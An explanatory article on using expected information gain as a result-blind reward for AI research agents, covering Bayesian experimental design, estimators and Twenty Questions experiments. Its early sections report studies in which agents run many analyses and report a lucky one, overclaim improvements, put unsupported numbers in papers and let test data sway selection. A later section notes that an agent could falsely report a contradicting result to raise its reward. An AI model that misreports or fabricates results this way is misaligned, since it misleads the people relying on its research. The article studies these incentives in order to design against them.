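# Expected information gain as a reward for choosing experiments

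## Why reward the choice of an experiment before its result is known

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much researchers are likely to learn from an experiment, and they can compute it before running the experiment. It comes from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that uses probability theory to decide which data are worth collecting. EIG can also serve as a reward for AI systems that do research, so that a system earns credit for choosing an informative experiment regardless of the result.

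### Research agents and training by reward

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments and interprets results. Most consist of a large language model that can write code, run it on a computer and read the output. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the usual workflow into generating a hypothesis, running the experiment, writing the paper and reviewing it. The choice of experiment matters most where nobody has set a score to beat. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on fifteen open problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. About half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. For these problems, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question before it runs anything.

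To train an agent by reward (reinforcement learning), developers let it attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The adjustment does not depend on why an attempt scored well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an example. A language model proposes ideas for training other models better, an automated system codes and runs each idea, and the reward is the resulting accuracy, or zero if the code fails. During training, the average reward rose but the best reward did not, as would happen if the model had learned to avoid failures without finding better ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which takes the same approach, calls the value of reinforcement learning for open-ended research unclear.

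### What an agent gains when pay follows the result

In that example, the developers' own system measured the accuracy. Problems arise when the agent analyses the data and writes up the finding itself, as happens in much of science.

Suppose an agent tests whether a compound slows the growth of a bacterium, and gets one point for reporting a statistically significant effect and nothing otherwise. By the usual convention, a result is significant if one at least that strong would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the compound does nothing, an agent that runs one planned test and reports it honestly gets 0.05 points on average. If it analyses the data in twenty ways, by strain, dose and hour of measurement, and reports whichever looks best, it averages 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64 points. The real figure would be lower, because this calculation treats the analyses as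 independent and analyses of one dataset overlap. If the agent runs one test but overclaims, reporting anything that clears a 10% threshold as an effect, it averages 0.1 points. If it invents the data, it gets the full point. An auditor who cancels the reward for every invention he catches would have to catch 95% of them to reduce the average reward for inventing data to the 0.05 points an honest agent gets.

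Even with perfect auditing, an agent rewarded for positive results has an incentive to choose experiments whose results are predictable. If it reports honestly, its expected reward is the probability of a positive result, so it does best by testing a compound already known to be an antibiotic. Rewarding surprising results instead would remove this incentive, but it would also reward flukes and coding errors, because they produce surprising results too.

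Current agents can do all of this without special training. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. By the arithmetic of the bacterium example, 54% corresponds to about 15 independent tests and 98% to about 76. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this did not help much because they had chosen the tests after looking at the data.

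Agents overclaim in ordinary runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) covers runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% truly beat the run's best so far, but the agents built later experiments on 91%. On a chip-design benchmark, the figures were 29% and 52%.

Fabrication is harder to count. Lee and colleagues report that 114 of their agents' 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because a paper described work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the records. But Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of those papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge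 also passed twice as many as the first, so the figure of 114 depends a good deal on the choice of judge.

All of these agents were following instructions, and none of the studies trained an agent with a reward for findings. But they show that models already sometimes behave this way, and reinforcement learning works by making the existing behaviours it rewards more frequent. Luo and colleagues came closer to testing the incentive itself. They examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that use an internal reward to decide which of their own experiments to build on or report. The researchers took sets of five candidate projects, ranked by how well each had done in training and validation, and reversed the scores on the final test data so that the worst candidate had the best test score. Test data should not influence this choice, because picking the run that happens to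 score best on them is another form of the twenty-analyses trick. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate when the scores were in their original order, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials after they were reversed. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Agents can, however, behave well when the people running them ask for it. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, caught every case. But agents can also follow instructions to behave badly. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told an agent to pick, among defensible analyses, the one with the result closest to the hypothesis. The number of runs in which the agent judged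 the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from 10 of 20 to 2 of 20. Rewarding an agent for its findings encourages the same kind of selection, thousands of times over.

Keeping the result-based reward and adding an automated reviewer could teach the agent to leave out its doubts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which such reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down statements that were critical or flagged risks.

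### Registered reports

The alternative is a result-blind reward, which depends on the choice of experiment and not on how the result turns out. The agent with the useless compound then gets the same reward whether it reports honestly, searches for a lucky analysis or makes the data up. It no longer gains anything by cheating, though the reward gives it no reason to be careful either.

Science journals have used a similar approach with human researchers since 2013, in a format called registered reports. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect data. If the reviewers and the editor approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whether or not the data support the hypotheses, provided the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that the evidence justifies. After the study, reviewers check those conditions but may not reconsider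 whether the study was worth doing. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, present the format as an answer to what they call the results paradox, in which scientists learn not to influence their results while journals, funders and evaluation committees reward them for clear, novel, positive ones.

If the format relieves that pressure, registered reports should contain fewer positive results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that used a variant of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some registered reports repeat earlier studies, and these might fail more often, but in the paper's preprint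 the gap is nearly as large without direct replications, at 96% against 50%.

The comparison does not show that registration caused the gap. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that authors may test riskier hypotheses when they know the journal will publish them whatever the result, and that the format may attract authors who were already careful. The two samples also came from different journals and covered different topics, as O'Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. She matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period that were as similar as possible in topic and design. The registered reports still had fewer supported hypotheses, but she too leaves the cause open.

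The 96% figure also can't be assumed to hold across science. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 55.5% of the 1,206 sports science papers that stated a hypothesis reported support for it. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons in psychology, which put positive results at 64% with preregistration against 79% without, and at 48% against 66%. Both comparisons pool registered reports with studies whose authors only filed a plan in advance, with no promise of publication, which probably dilutes any effect of the promise.

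The most telling case may be the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published registered reports alongside ordinary papers for 17 years from 1976. According to *Registered reports*, an analysis of these early examples, 28.4% of the statistical tests in the ordinary papers were significant, against 8.4% in the registered ones. Most scientists believe that there are no psychic effects, in which case about 5% of honest tests should be significant. The rate in the registered reports is statistically compatible with that figure, and the rate in the ordinary papers is well above it. If all the hypotheses are false, the difference can't be explained by registered reports testing riskier ones, though it could still be explained by their authors being more careful.

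The two explanations that involve researchers' incentives are that the promise of publication may make people report more faithfully, or that it may make them choose bolder tests. Either would be encouraging for training agents. It is unknown how much of the gap each explains, and psychologists, who have careers and reputations, are an imperfect guide to how a language model will respond to training.

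### What replaces the result

Registered reports work because the editor and reviewers still judge the study. Before the journal promises to publish it regardless of the result, they must find that the plan can answer a coherent question "of sufficient scientific interest" (*Practical routes to preregistration*). Without that judgement, every experiment would earn the same reward, and an agent could collect it by running a trivial one, such as weighing the same compound again. If the reward never depends on results, the agent needs some other guide to which hypotheses are worth testing.

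Human referees could judge a handful of proposals before the results are known. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) imagines systems that generate millions of plausible hypotheses and thousands of defensible designs, and argues that selection then becomes the bottleneck. Expected information gain uses prior beliefs, instead of a referee, to judge each proposal. An experiment will teach a lot if those beliefs are divided and the result depends on which of them is right, but little if they already settle the question. *JANUS* (2026) describes a research system that already makes a similar forecast. Before the system runs a proposal, a model scores it on the expected improvement over the best result so far, the information it would give about which direction to pursue next, and the new directions it might open.

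Making "teach a lot" precise takes a few terms. A hypothesis, h, is one possible answer to the question: the compound slows growth, or it does not. The design, x, is the experiment chosen, and the outcome, y, is what the experimenter observes on running it. The scorer is the model whose beliefs determine the reward; it may or may not be the agent itself. Its prior, p(h), is the probability it gives each hypothesis before the outcome is in. Its outcome model, p(y | h, x), is the probability of each outcome if a given hypothesis is true, which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the outcome is known:

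p(h | x, y) = p(h) · p(y | h, x) / p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome, averaged over the hypotheses. Suppose the scorer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the compound working, and a probability of 0.8 to a positive test if it works and 0.05 if it does not. The probability that it works is then 0.40 / 0.425, or 94%, after a positive test and 0.10 / 0.575, or 17%, after a negative test.

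Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a lower entropy, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

The same formula applies to beliefs. A scorer that gives the compound an even chance has 1 bit of uncertainty about it, and one that is already 90% sure has 0.469 bits. No experiment can be expected to remove more uncertainty than the scorer has. With the same test, the compound the scorer is 90% sure about is the worse choice, although a reward for positive results would favor it. In the worked example, a positive test lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.32 and a negative test lowers it to 0.67. EIG is the average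 of these drops, weighted by how probable the scorer thinks each outcome is.

Papers differ in how they calculate information gain and in the units they use. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) counts the hypotheses that remain after a test, so narrowing eight to two yields log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. This shortcut matches the reduction in entropy when the remaining hypotheses are equally likely both before and after the test. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores research agents' designs by expected entropy reduction per unit of cost. It uses natural logarithms, so it reports information in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

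Rewarding an agent this way requires a hypothesis set, a prior, an outcome model and a measure of worth. An experiment cannot earn reward for pointing to an answer outside the hypothesis set. The prior determines which questions count as open, so whoever states it partly controls the reward. The outcome model determines which experiments could tell the hypotheses apart. Entropy is the usual measure of worth, but it ignores how much a question matters. Whether a compound slows a bacterium and whether it slows a pandemic are each worth at most one bit. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* makes this point with rare events of high consequence, which may deserve attention even when the expected information gain is modest.

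## How expected information gain is computed

In the bacterium test, a positive result has probability 0.425 and reduces entropy by 0.68 bits, while a negative result has probability 0.575 and reduces it by 0.33 bits. The EIG is the probability-weighted average of these reductions, 0.425 × 0.68 + 0.575 × 0.33, or about 0.48 bits.

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced expected information gain as a way to compare experiments. Lindley derived it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a receiver tries to recover a message from a noisy signal. He treated the hypothesis as the message and the experiment's outcome as the signal. He intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", although statisticians later showed that it also follows from decision theory.

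### Two forms of the same quantity

EIG has two equivalent forms. The first compares the scorer's uncertainty about the hypothesis before and after the experiment:

EIG(x) = H(h) − Σ_y p(y | x) · H(h | x, y)

Here H(h) is the entropy of the prior, H(h | x, y) is the entropy of the posterior after outcome y, and the sum covers every possible outcome.

The second form compares uncertainties about the outcome:

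EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ_h p(h) · H(y | h, x)

H(y | x) measures how hard the outcome is to predict beforehand. H(y | h, x) measures how hard it would still be to predict if h were known to be true, and the sum averages this over the prior. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing which h is true, excluding any that comes from measurement error or other noise.

The two forms are equal because of Bayes' rule. Dividing both sides of the rule by p(h) gives

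p(h | x, y) / p(h) = p(y | h, x) / p(y | x)

Taking the logarithm of each side and averaging over all pairs of hypothesis and outcome turns the left side into the first form and the right side into the second. Information theorists call the result mutual information. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) uses "expected information gain" and "mutual information" interchangeably.

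The equality requires probabilities that fit together by Bayes' rule, and those of a language model often do not. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, reports tests of BED-LLM, a system that plays Twenty Questions. A language model proposes questions, and the system picks the one with the highest estimated EIG. Normally, the system uses the second form, with a prior built from the language model's guesses and an outcome model taken from the language model. One variant used the first form, with the language model supplying the probability of each answer and its beliefs after hearing that answer. With GPT-4o and animals as the targets, the variant identified the target in 70% of games, compared with 93% for the normal version. The variant did worse with all six language models and on all three sets of targets.

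Both forms measure only learning about h, so the best experiment depends on what h stands for. Huan and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single sensor measures a substance drifting across a square. The best position for the sensor is in one part of the square if h is the location of the source, and in a quite different part if h is the concentration at a particular spot some time later.

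### A worked example

Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, and the scorer's prior is 0.5. The probability of a positive result is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A positive result raises the scorer's belief to 0.9, and a negative result lowers it to 0.1. The prior has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.469 bits remain after either result, so the EIG is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

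The second form gives the same number. Before the test, the outcome is as hard to predict as a fair coin, so its entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knew whether the hypothesis was true could predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of noise.

If the scorer gives the hypothesis only a 5% chance, the same test is worth much less, because there is less left to learn:

| | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.05 |
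|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result | 0.500 | 0.140 |
| Belief after a positive result | 0.900 | 0.321 |
| Belief after a negative result | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| Entropy of the prior (bits) | 1.000 | 0.286 |
| Average entropy of the posterior | 0.469 | 0.171 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 1.000 | 0.584 |
| Average entropy of the outcome, given the hypothesis | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| **EIG** | **0.531** | **0.115** |

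The prior can also change which of two tests is better. At a prior of 0.5, this test has a higher expected information gain than the one from the bacterium example, 0.531 bits compared with 0.480. At a prior of 0.05, the bacterium test is slightly better, with 0.120 bits compared with 0.115, because it has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and most positive results are false alarms when the hypothesis is probably false.

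Some comparisons between experiments hold for every prior. Suppose a third test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Anyone with the 0.9/0.1 test could imitate this test by randomly reversing each result with probability 1/8. Adding noise cannot add information, so the 0.9/0.1 test has at least as high an EIG at every prior. Lindley's paper already compared some pairs of experiments without reference to a prior. For such pairs, a scorer with a poor prior still ranks the experiments correctly, provided its outcome model is right.

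### Why an unpredictable outcome can be worthless

Suppose the agent proposes tossing a fair coin unrelated to the hypothesis. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the 0.9/0.1 test at a prior of 0.5. But knowing the hypothesis does not help predict the toss, so the average entropy given the hypothesis is also 1 bit, and the EIG is 0. A reward for unpredictable outcomes would be the same for the coin toss and the test at a prior of 0.5, and higher for the coin toss at a prior of 0.05.

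Rainforth makes the same point with a system that asks people questions to learn which films they like. The answer to a question can be completely unpredictable to the system and still reveal nothing about the person's taste in films.

In the Twenty Questions experiments, one variant of BED-LLM chose the question with the most unpredictable answer instead of the one with the highest EIG. Its success rate was 5 to 25 percentage points lower than BED-LLM's across all 18 combinations of language model and target set. The smaller gaps are individually within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a lower rate in all 18. The variant still did much better than asking the language model for a good question. Unpredictability is a decent guide to information in Twenty Questions because most answers are fairly clear once one knows the target.

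Huan and colleagues note that if the noise is the same for every design, the second term of the second form is constant, so the design with the highest outcome entropy also has the highest EIG. This condition may not hold when a research agent chooses its own experiments, because it can choose noisier measurements, smaller samples or a random number generator.

### Why EIG is never negative

A single result can make the scorer less certain. In the example with a prior of 0.05, a positive result raises the scorer's belief to 0.321 and its entropy from 0.286 bits to 0.906. But entropy cannot rise on average across the possible results, weighted by the scorer's own probabilities.

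Expected information gain is never negative because of two facts. The first is that the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable the scorer thinks each outcome is, always average to the prior. Here 0.14 × 0.321 + 0.86 × 0.006 is 0.05, up to rounding. The second is that entropy plotted against probability forms an arch, which peaks at 0.5. A straight line between two points on an arch lies below it, so the average entropy of the two posteriors is lower than the entropy of the prior. The two are equal only if every outcome leaves the scorer's belief unchanged, as in the coin toss. The same argument works for any number of hypotheses.

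The guarantee depends on using the scorer's own probabilities. If the hypothesis is true, positive results occur 90% of the time instead of the 14% that the scorer predicts, and the scorer's entropy rises by 0.53 bits on average. The test is still useful because it moves the scorer towards the truth, but the prediction that the scorer would end up more certain was wrong.

### Why an agent is not paid twice for one fact

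Research usually takes more than one experiment. If the scorer uses the posterior from each experiment as the prior for the next, the expected gains add up. The expected gain from the first experiment is the initial entropy minus the average entropy after one result. The expected gain from the second is the average entropy after one result minus the average after two. The middle terms cancel in the sum, so the total is the initial entropy minus the average entropy at the end. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proves this for sequences of any length, including those in which each design depends on earlier outcomes.

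If the scorer's hypotheses form a finite list, entropy cannot fall below zero. The expected total therefore cannot exceed the initial entropy, however many experiments the agent runs. (Over a continuous range of hypotheses there is no such limit, because there is always another decimal place to learn.)

Suppose an agent repeats the 0.9/0.1 test, starting from a prior of 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.531 bits for the first run, 0.211 for the second, 0.120 for the third and 0.060 for the fourth. These add up to 0.922 bits, and with more runs the total approaches 1 bit but never reaches it. The agent still earns some reward for later runs because each one reduces the chance of error.

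If the scorer used the original prior for every run, it would award 0.531 bits each time. After four runs, the agent would have collected 2.12 bits for answering a question with only 1 bit of uncertainty, and it would have no reason to move on to another question.

One remaining problem with carrying the posterior forward is that the limit on total reward applies to the average over possible histories, so a single history can exceed it. If the first two runs disagree, to which the scorer assigns a probability of 18%, its probability for the hypothesis returns to 0.5 and the reward for the third run is 0.531 bits again. The three rewards then add up to 1.27 bits. If the first two runs agree, the third reward is only 0.03 bits and the total is 0.77. The reward for an experiment therefore depends on earlier results, though not on its own, and an agent could raise the reward for its next test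 by falsely reporting a result that contradicts an earlier one.

The other gap concerns repeats that add no new information. If the agent reruns an analysis on the same data with the same code, the second result is bound to match the first. A correct outcome model would predict this, so the EIG would be zero, but a scorer that treats every run as a fresh test would award 0.211 bits. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) makes the common simplifying assumption that, given the hypothesis and the design, each outcome is independent of the earlier ones. That is reasonable for many different questions about one target, but it is wrong for a rerun script.

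Although EIG is additive, an agent should not always choose the experiment with the highest immediate EIG, because an experiment that yields little information by itself may make a much better second experiment possible. Foster and colleagues compare this to cutting a line twice to get three pieces that are as even as possible. Someone who plans only one cut ahead cuts at 1/2 and then has to cut one of the halves. The best plan is to cut at 1/3 and 2/3, even though its first cut looks worse on its own.

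### Why EIG is hard to estimate

The examples so far have two hypotheses and two outcomes, which makes the sums short. A real question may have thousands of possible answers, and the outcome may be a growth curve or a table of measurements. Researchers then have to estimate EIG from random samples. The usual starting point is the second form, written as a single average:

EIG(x) = average over h and y of [ log p(y | h, x) − log p(y | x) ]

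The outcome model gives the first term directly, but the second is harder to compute because p(y | x) is itself an average, over all hypotheses, of the probability of y under each one. The second term therefore has an average inside a logarithm inside another average, and the inner average must be recomputed for every outcome.

The most direct approach is nested Monte Carlo, which uses one set of random samples inside another. The program draws a hypothesis from the prior and uses it to simulate an outcome y of experiment x. It then draws M new hypotheses from the prior and averages the probability of y under each to estimate p(y | x). It subtracts the logarithm of this estimate from the logarithm of the probability of y under the original hypothesis. The program repeats this N times and averages the differences.

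This estimate of the EIG is too high on average because the formula subtracts the logarithm of the inner average, which tends to be too low. Errors in the inner average cancel out, but the resulting errors in its logarithm do not. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate of 0.1 lowers the logarithm by 2.32 bits, while an estimate of 0.9 raises it by only 0.85.

For the 0.9/0.1 test at a prior of 0.5, the true EIG is 0.531 bits, and we can calculate each method's error exactly. The table shows what each method would give on average with unlimited outer samples. The third column is for the contrastive bound, an alternative explained below.

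| Extra hypotheses drawn per outcome | Nested Monte Carlo (bits) | Contrastive bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.268 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| 100 | 0.536 | 0.526 |

With one extra hypothesis per outcome, nested Monte Carlo gives more than the 1 bit that the question contains. More outer samples would not help. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that the estimate settles on a wrong answer if N grows while M stays fixed, so both have to grow. Making the typical error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples with an ordinary average, but about 1,000 times as many with nested Monte Carlo, even with the best split between M and N. Huan and colleagues describe refinements that reduce the computation, such as drawing the inner hypotheses mainly from those that fit the simulated outcome. Another refinement, which combines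 estimates made with different numbers of inner samples, brings the factor of 1,000 back down to about 100.

The bias can change which experiment looks best because it varies with the design. It is zero for the unrelated coin toss, since every hypothesis gives heads the same probability. Huan and colleagues show a simple example, with an exact solution, in which the bias hides the location of the best design. This is a particular concern when EIG is a training reward, because reinforcement learning would push the agent towards designs whose EIG the estimator overestimates.

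### Adding up the outcomes directly

Nested Monte Carlo is unnecessary when the experiment has only a few possible outcomes, such as positive and negative. The program can then draw N hypotheses once and use them for every outcome:

EIG(x) ≈ Σ_y [ average over the N hypotheses of p(y | hₙ, x) · log p(y | hₙ, x) ] − Σ_y p̄(y) · log p̄(y)

Here p̄(y) is the average probability that the N hypotheses give to outcome y. The formula is the second form of EIG, computed over a sample of hypotheses instead of the full set. Rainforth and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at the ordinary rate, and they confirm this on a model from experimental psychology. The estimate is still somewhat biased, but downward instead of upward. For example, with a single sampled hypothesis, the two sums cancel and the estimate is zero.

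If the hypotheses also form a short list, the program doesn't need to sample. It can include every hypothesis, weighted by its current probability, as in the worked example. Kriz and colleagues calculate their reward this way when they train a language model to play Twenty Questions. They fix a list of possible targets, and a second, larger language model supplies the probability of each answer for each target. After each answer, they update the targets' probabilities for the next question. This gives the exact EIG for the targets on the list, given the second model's probabilities. The researchers note that it may not be exact for all the targets one might care about.

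Computing expected information gain requires running the outcome model once for each combination of hypothesis and proposed design. That is manageable for a few hundred targets and yes/no questions, but impossible if the outcome is a page of text, because nobody can list all the pages that an experiment might produce.

### The contrastive bound

When neither direct method is practical, researchers often use an estimate that errs on the low side. As before, the program draws a hypothesis h₀ and simulates an outcome y from it. It then draws L other hypotheses as decoys and calculates

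log [ p(y | h₀, x) / ( (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ p(y | hₗ, x) ) ]

where the sum covers h₀ and all L decoys. The score is high if h₀ explains the outcome much better than the decoys do, and averaging it over many simulations gives the estimate. The only change from nested Monte Carlo is that h₀ now counts towards the average in the denominator. Since h₀ produced the outcome, it tends to give that outcome a high probability. Including it makes the denominator larger and the estimate smaller.

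Foster and colleagues prove that, on average, the result never exceeds the true EIG and approaches it as L grows. They prove the same for the total gain over a sequence of experiments. Leaving h₀ out of the denominator gives an upper bound, so the two estimates bracket the true value. With ten extra hypotheses, the bounds in the table put the test's EIG between 0.488 and 0.582 bits. Foster and colleagues prefer the lower bound for training because it is more stable. Without h₀, an outcome that none of the extra hypotheses can explain produces a very large score.

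The lower bound avoids this because it cannot exceed log(L + 1). The denominator is p(y | h₀, x) / (L + 1) plus nonnegative terms, so the ratio is at most L + 1. With 15 decoys, for example, no experiment can score more than 4 bits.

This can be a serious limitation when a question has many possible answers. Suppose there are 1,000, all equally likely. An experiment that reliably narrows them to ten has an EIG of 6.6 bits, and one that identifies the correct answer has an EIG of about 10. With 15 decoys, they score about 3.9 and 4.0. An agent trained on these scores would have little reason to prefer the second experiment, even though only that one settles the question. Raising the ceiling to 10 bits takes 1,023 decoys, and each further bit roughly doubles the number.

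## Training language models on the score

Researchers who can compute EIG can use it to grade the experiments a language model proposes. They can then run the highest-graded of several proposals, or train the model on the grades so that its first proposal is good.

### How untrained models choose

Scoring a choice of experiment correctly requires the true prior and outcome model, which nobody has in most real science. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides ten simulated environments based on published scientific models. In one, an agent chooses where to measure a signal in order to locate its source. In another, it asks for the length of a dugong at a given age to learn how dugongs grow. Each environment is a program that draws hidden parameters from a prior and simulates the result of any experiment the agent requests, so the researchers can estimate the EIG of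 every choice under the model that generates the data.

The agent runs up to ten experiments. The researchers compare each experiment's EIG with the highest EIG among 100 random experiments and call the shortfall EIG regret. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models they tested, all of which are now old. Choosing informative experiments and predicting well were partly separate skills. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments even though its experiments were less informative.

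After ten experiments, models told what they were studying often predicted worse than models given only unlabelled numbers. Sometimes a model started with a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the origin, and did not revise it as measurements came in. In an environment about choosing between money now and more money later, prediction errors grew with the number of experiments. Calculations of EIG assume that the experimenter will update correctly on the result, which these models often failed to do.

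*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) still uses BoxingGym as a test but leaves out two of the ten environments, because a language model plays the human participants in them. An agent that experiments on a language model learns about that model's preferences and has no underlying mechanism to discover.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) studies people and language models in a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A player looking for hidden ships can ask a partner questions, but the partner may answer only yes or no. This rule limits the EIG of any question to 1 bit. Without it, a player could get the highest possible EIG by asking for the coordinates of all the ships, since EIG doesn't account for the effort of answering.

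The questions are short programs that a computer can run on many imagined boards to count how often the answer is yes. If the answers are reliable, this count is enough to compute the EIG, and the best question is the one that splits the boards most evenly between yes and no. The researchers use such calculations to improve an agent's choices during the game, without any training.

### Asking the best of several questions

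BED-LLM, the Twenty Questions player from the previous section, also works without training. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a game in which the target is a famous person, and the answers so far show that the person is male and was born in the 20th century.

The system first prompts the language model for a varied batch of people who fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. It then checks each name against every earlier answer and discards the name if the model gives any of those answers too low a probability. The remaining names get equal probabilities. The model then proposes questions and estimates the probability of each answer for each person on the list, which is enough to compute EIG by the second form. The system asks the question with the highest EIG, records the answer and repeats the process,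 keeping the names that still fit.

Choudhury and colleagues give these illustrative values for five proposed questions:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

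The answers to the first two questions are already obvious, and the last question is almost as uninformative as the unrelated coin toss.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With GPT-4o and 100 animals as targets, asking the model for a good question identified 45% of the targets. Having it reason before each question raised this to 62%. When the model was given the same proposed questions as BED-LLM and had to judge which was the most informative, it reached 70%. Computing the EIG instead raised the success rate to 93%. But when the system computed EIG without checking its candidate animals against earlier answers, the rate fell to 25%, well below the 45% from asking the model directly. GPT-4o often suggests animals that contradict earlier answers, and it does so more as the game gets longer. When the EIG is computed over such a list, it favors questions that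 distinguish between animals already ruled out.

Across six language models and three sets of targets, the success rate was 16 to 72 percentage points higher than with simply asking the model for a question. It more than doubled in 10 of the 18 combinations.

In a second task, the system could ask a simulated user five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste in films before recommending ten. BED-LLM still improved the recommendations. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer had worked fairly well in Twenty Questions, but here it did no better than asking the model for a question. Questions about taste often have no clear answer, even for someone who knows the user's taste.

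The drawback of BED-LLM is that it takes a lot of computation. With 15 candidates and 15 proposed questions, the settings in one later implementation, it needs 225 sets of answer probabilities per turn, in addition to generating and checking the candidates. Training can move this work to before the game by teaching the model to ask the kind of question that the calculation would have picked. Researchers call this amortisation, because the computation done once in training benefits all later uses.

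### Scoring with the model's own beliefs

Two methods from 2026 train a model in this way. Both use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts from the same starting point. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Only differences within a group affect training, so an estimator that overstates the EIG of every question by the same amount does no harm. Nested Monte Carlo's error varies with the question, so it can distort those differences.

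In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ASIG to train two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 targets in 20 categories such as fruits, rivers and musical instruments. A larger model, given the target, answers the questions.

The model first plays games to produce a set of half-finished ones. From each of these positions, it makes eight attempts of up to three questions each. The first part of the reward is the EIG of the first question, which is between 0 and 1 bit. The program calculates it by BED-LLM's procedure, using candidates and answer probabilities from the model being trained. The second part gives 5 points for naming the target within the three questions and −1 for every question that does not name it.

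Hartmann and colleagues added the reward for success because gathering information and knowing when to guess are different skills. EIG alone rewards guessing only weakly. With 15 equally likely candidates left, guessing one of them has an EIG of about 0.35 bits, compared with nearly 1 bit for a question that splits them into seven and eight. In early trials, the untrained model rarely guessed. They therefore used only the reward for success in the first 20 of 40 rounds of training and introduced EIG after that.

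Even then, success affects the reward more than how informative the questions are. After the program rescales the points, a correct guess on the first question earns 1.85 and three misses earn −1, while the best possible question earns only 1 point more than a useless one. Most of the reward therefore depends on the result. This is harmless in Twenty Questions, because a separate model decides whether the guess is right. But if a research agent reported its own successes, this reward would bring back the incentives that a result-blind reward is meant to remove.

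The table shows the percentage of games that each system won on two categories absent from training, averaged over five repeats:

| Model and targets | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14 billion, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

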